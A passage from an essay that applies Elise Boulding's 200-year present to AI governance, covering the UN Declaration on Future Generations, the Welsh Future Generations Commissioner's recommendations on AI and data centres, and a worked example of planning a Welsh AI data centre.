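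Pérez-Ortiz therefore asks researchers to map the wider system before they build anything. She wants funders to insist on a comparison with doing the job without AI. She says those who govern AI should require independent monitoring after launch and decide in advance what would lead them to withdraw a system.

Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, draws on the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, who argues that each generation holds the planet in trust and owes the next a comparable inheritance. For Brown Weiss, this means keeping options open, passing the planet on in no worse condition and giving people fair access to its benefits. Utz turns the duty into five design principles for developers of image and text generators:

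- present not using AI as a real option
- fit the size of an output to the task
- delete whatever users do not choose to keep
- show the energy or water cost of each request
- build in pauses before costly operations

These are modest measures for so large a duty. Utz acknowledges that accounting for harm spread across future generations remains an open problem.

The past plays a much smaller part in these arguments than in Boulding's. Wallach, for instance, mentions the printing press, industrialisation and the internet only to note that such transitions were rarely smooth.

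### Public bodies for future generations

In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), world leaders pledged to harness "existing, new and emerging technologies" and reduce their risks through effective and fair governance. The Declaration doesn't mention AI and has no means of enforcing the pledge. The leaders agreed to review progress during the General Assembly's eighty-third session, which opens in September 2028.

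The leaders also took note of a proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations but did not agree to create the post. According to the United Nations page tracking the proposal, *Paragraph 32(a)*, officials have prepared terms of reference and a budget, but the appointment is on hold because of the organisation's finances and continuing reforms.

The Declaration defines future generations as those "that do not yet exist", which excludes babies born today. Boulding's frame puts those babies at the centre, which matters for AI because many of the people who will live longest with today's decisions are children now.

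The same summit adopted a Global Digital Compact, which does cover AI. In the Stimson Center's *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (2025), Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo try to connect the two agreements and propose a Global AI Foresight Network.

Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who acts as guardian of future generations' interests under a 2015 law. The law requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, counts 55 bodies under the law, including the Welsh ministers, local councils and health boards. None of them is an AI company. The Commissioner can press a council about where a data centre goes but has no authority over the models that run in it.

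The Commissioner can advise, carry out research and make recommendations. The Commissioner's strongest power is to formally review, under section 20 of the Act, whether a public body is protecting future generations' ability to meet their needs. A body that receives a recommendation under that section must take all reasonable steps to follow it. However, the Act's *Duty to follow recommendations* allows the body to refuse for "good reason" or to choose another course, provided it publishes its reasons. The Commissioner cannot overrule a refusal, though they can make it embarrassing for the body.

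Derek Walker, who has held the post since 2023, made AI one of his areas of focus. Future Generations Wales' *A Well-being Economy* sets out his 2025 recommendation that the Welsh Government establish a commission on AI's impact on public services, work and digital infrastructure. The Welsh Government of the time answered "Not applicable", explaining in its *Annex 1* (2026) that it already had an AI advisory group and ethical guidelines for public bodies. Wales elected a new government in May 2026, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026) announced that Walker would ask it for updated answers by 1 November.

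Later that month, Walker called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards, as Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, reports that the charity CPRW supports a pause until the centres' combined environmental impact is known. A recommendation from Walker's 2026 section 20 review, Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for "energy"), would oblige ministers to act or explain themselves, which a public call does not do by itself.

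Walker (2026), in *A Warning from the Future*, came close to the forward half of Boulding's window when he urged the new government to plan a century ahead instead of only for its first few months. He didn't mention AI there, and the Act's own goals extend only to 2050. Unlike the representatives in the Future Design experiments, who sat in the group while it decided, he mostly has to influence decisions from outside.

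### AI between 1926 and 2126

Applying the 200-year present to AI goes beyond anything Boulding or these institutions have proposed. The current window contains the whole history of AI as a field. Someone who turns 100 on 6 December 2026 was 29 in the summer of 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name.

*The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) revisits the proposal for that workshop. The four researchers who wrote it expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months over the summer. They listed only technical concerns and did not ask what success would do to jobs, incomes or economic power. Funding dried up in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Progress sped up with deep neural networks from 2012, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, a week before our centenarian turned 96.

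A baby born on 6 December 2026 will be about 15 months old in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher ("Research acceleration", September 2026). If the company meets its target, she will grow up with such systems from before she can speak in sentences. If it is ten years late, she will be 11 when they arrive. In both cases she could live most of her life after the change, so people who disagree about the timetable can still agree that they should prepare for her adulthood. The timetable matters much more for how soon they need to start preparing.

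### The objection from pace

Boulding used her frame to teach patience. Her examples, such as the campaign against the slave trade, took generations, but AI changes from month to month. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Görgen reports that the signatories warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The UN's review of its Declaration will start at least six months after OpenAI's target date.

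A decision made quickly can have consequences that last for decades. In January 1926, after less than a year's study, a committee of experts advised the US government that it had no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Pérez-Ortiz similarly argues that early choices about the design and governance of any technology can entrench behaviour that continues after the harm is obvious.

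The 200-year present is most useful for decisions that people cannot reverse. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies. But a company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, so a regulator does not need to think about 2126 before allowing a minor update.

Patience could still be dangerous. Elgin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Wisdom*, expects superintelligence within five to ten years and thinks that correcting its course will then be virtually impossible. This claim is much stronger than the July statement's. If he is right, people cannot rely on later generations to repair today's mistakes, and the hopeful lesson that large changes take several lifetimes would be bad advice. A regulator would need to consider the whole of Boulding's 200-year present but act faster than her approach usually suggests.

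In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asks governments to hire more technical experts, revise their policies more quickly as AI improves, and combine scenarios with specific numerical projections. These recommendations are compatible with a century-long view of AI's consequences.

### Is the past century a useful guide?

AI may also be so unlike earlier technologies that their history teaches us little about it. Tippett thinks so. She calls AI "more than a tool" and expects it to shape the future alongside people. AI might take part in a debate about whether to ban it, which earlier harmful technologies such as leaded petrol could not do. The same difficulty applies to Boulding's comparison with parents, because nobody has watched this new kind of agent grow up before.

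However, history has uses other than prediction. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop in which 12 people from business, policy and technology considered two scenarios of life with AI in 2045. The organisers added history to backcasting, the method of working backwards from an imagined future that Boulding's workshops also used. They thought history could make speculation more realistic. They also thought it could free the imagination, because people who see how much the present differs from the past find it easier to believe that the future will differ too. Greater realism would have helped Boulding's workshops rule out fanciful causes.

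We can probably learn more from the past century about people and institutions than about what AI will be able to do. In many cases, companies profited early and the public suffered the consequences later, and regulators can learn from those cases even if AI has no precedent. This evidence will become less useful if AI systems take over much of the work of companies and regulators. The Dartmouth proposal was wrong about how long its project would take, though Görgen points out that it was right about the direction. That error is a reason for caution about predicted dates.

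### A data centre in Wales

Suppose Welsh planners have to decide whether to approve a large AI data centre on former mining land. Looking at the first half of the window, they would ask what the last big industry left behind. In 1966, a colliery waste tip slid onto a school and houses in Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Sixty years later, Wales is still setting up an authority for disused tips, under a law passed in 2025. The planners would then ask who will pay to clear the site if the operator no longer exists in 2060, and they might require the money in advance.

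For the second half, they could imagine a child born nearby today. She will turn 24 in 2050, when the Act's goals are due, and 50 in 2076. The servers will last a few years, but a power line, a claim on the local water supply or a new power station could last for much of her life. The planners could ask which of these commitments will outlast the need for the data centre, and set an expiry date or a regular review for each.

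Small nuclear reactors are already part of the Welsh debate (for example, Wilkinson-Dix, 2026, *Data Centres, SMRs and the challenge for Plaid*). If reactors supplied the power, their waste would need care long after 2126. Boulding made nuclear waste an exception to her horizon, so the planners would have to look further ahead than her frame otherwise requires.

These questions also apply to Walker's pause. Ministers can lift a pause at any time, whereas a finished data centre is hard to remove, which is a reason to wait if waiting does little harm. But it may do a lot of harm, because a town that needs work could lose the investment, and the company might build the same data centre in another country, with the same or higher emissions.

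Planners can't use the frame to predict which of these things will happen. It also gives them no way to weigh a job in 2027 against a water shortage in 2080, so two people who both care about the child could reasonably vote differently. Nor can they use it to predict whether the AI in the building will help to cure diseases or help criminals to attack hospitals. How the AI is used could affect the child's life more than the building does, and Welsh planners have no control over it.
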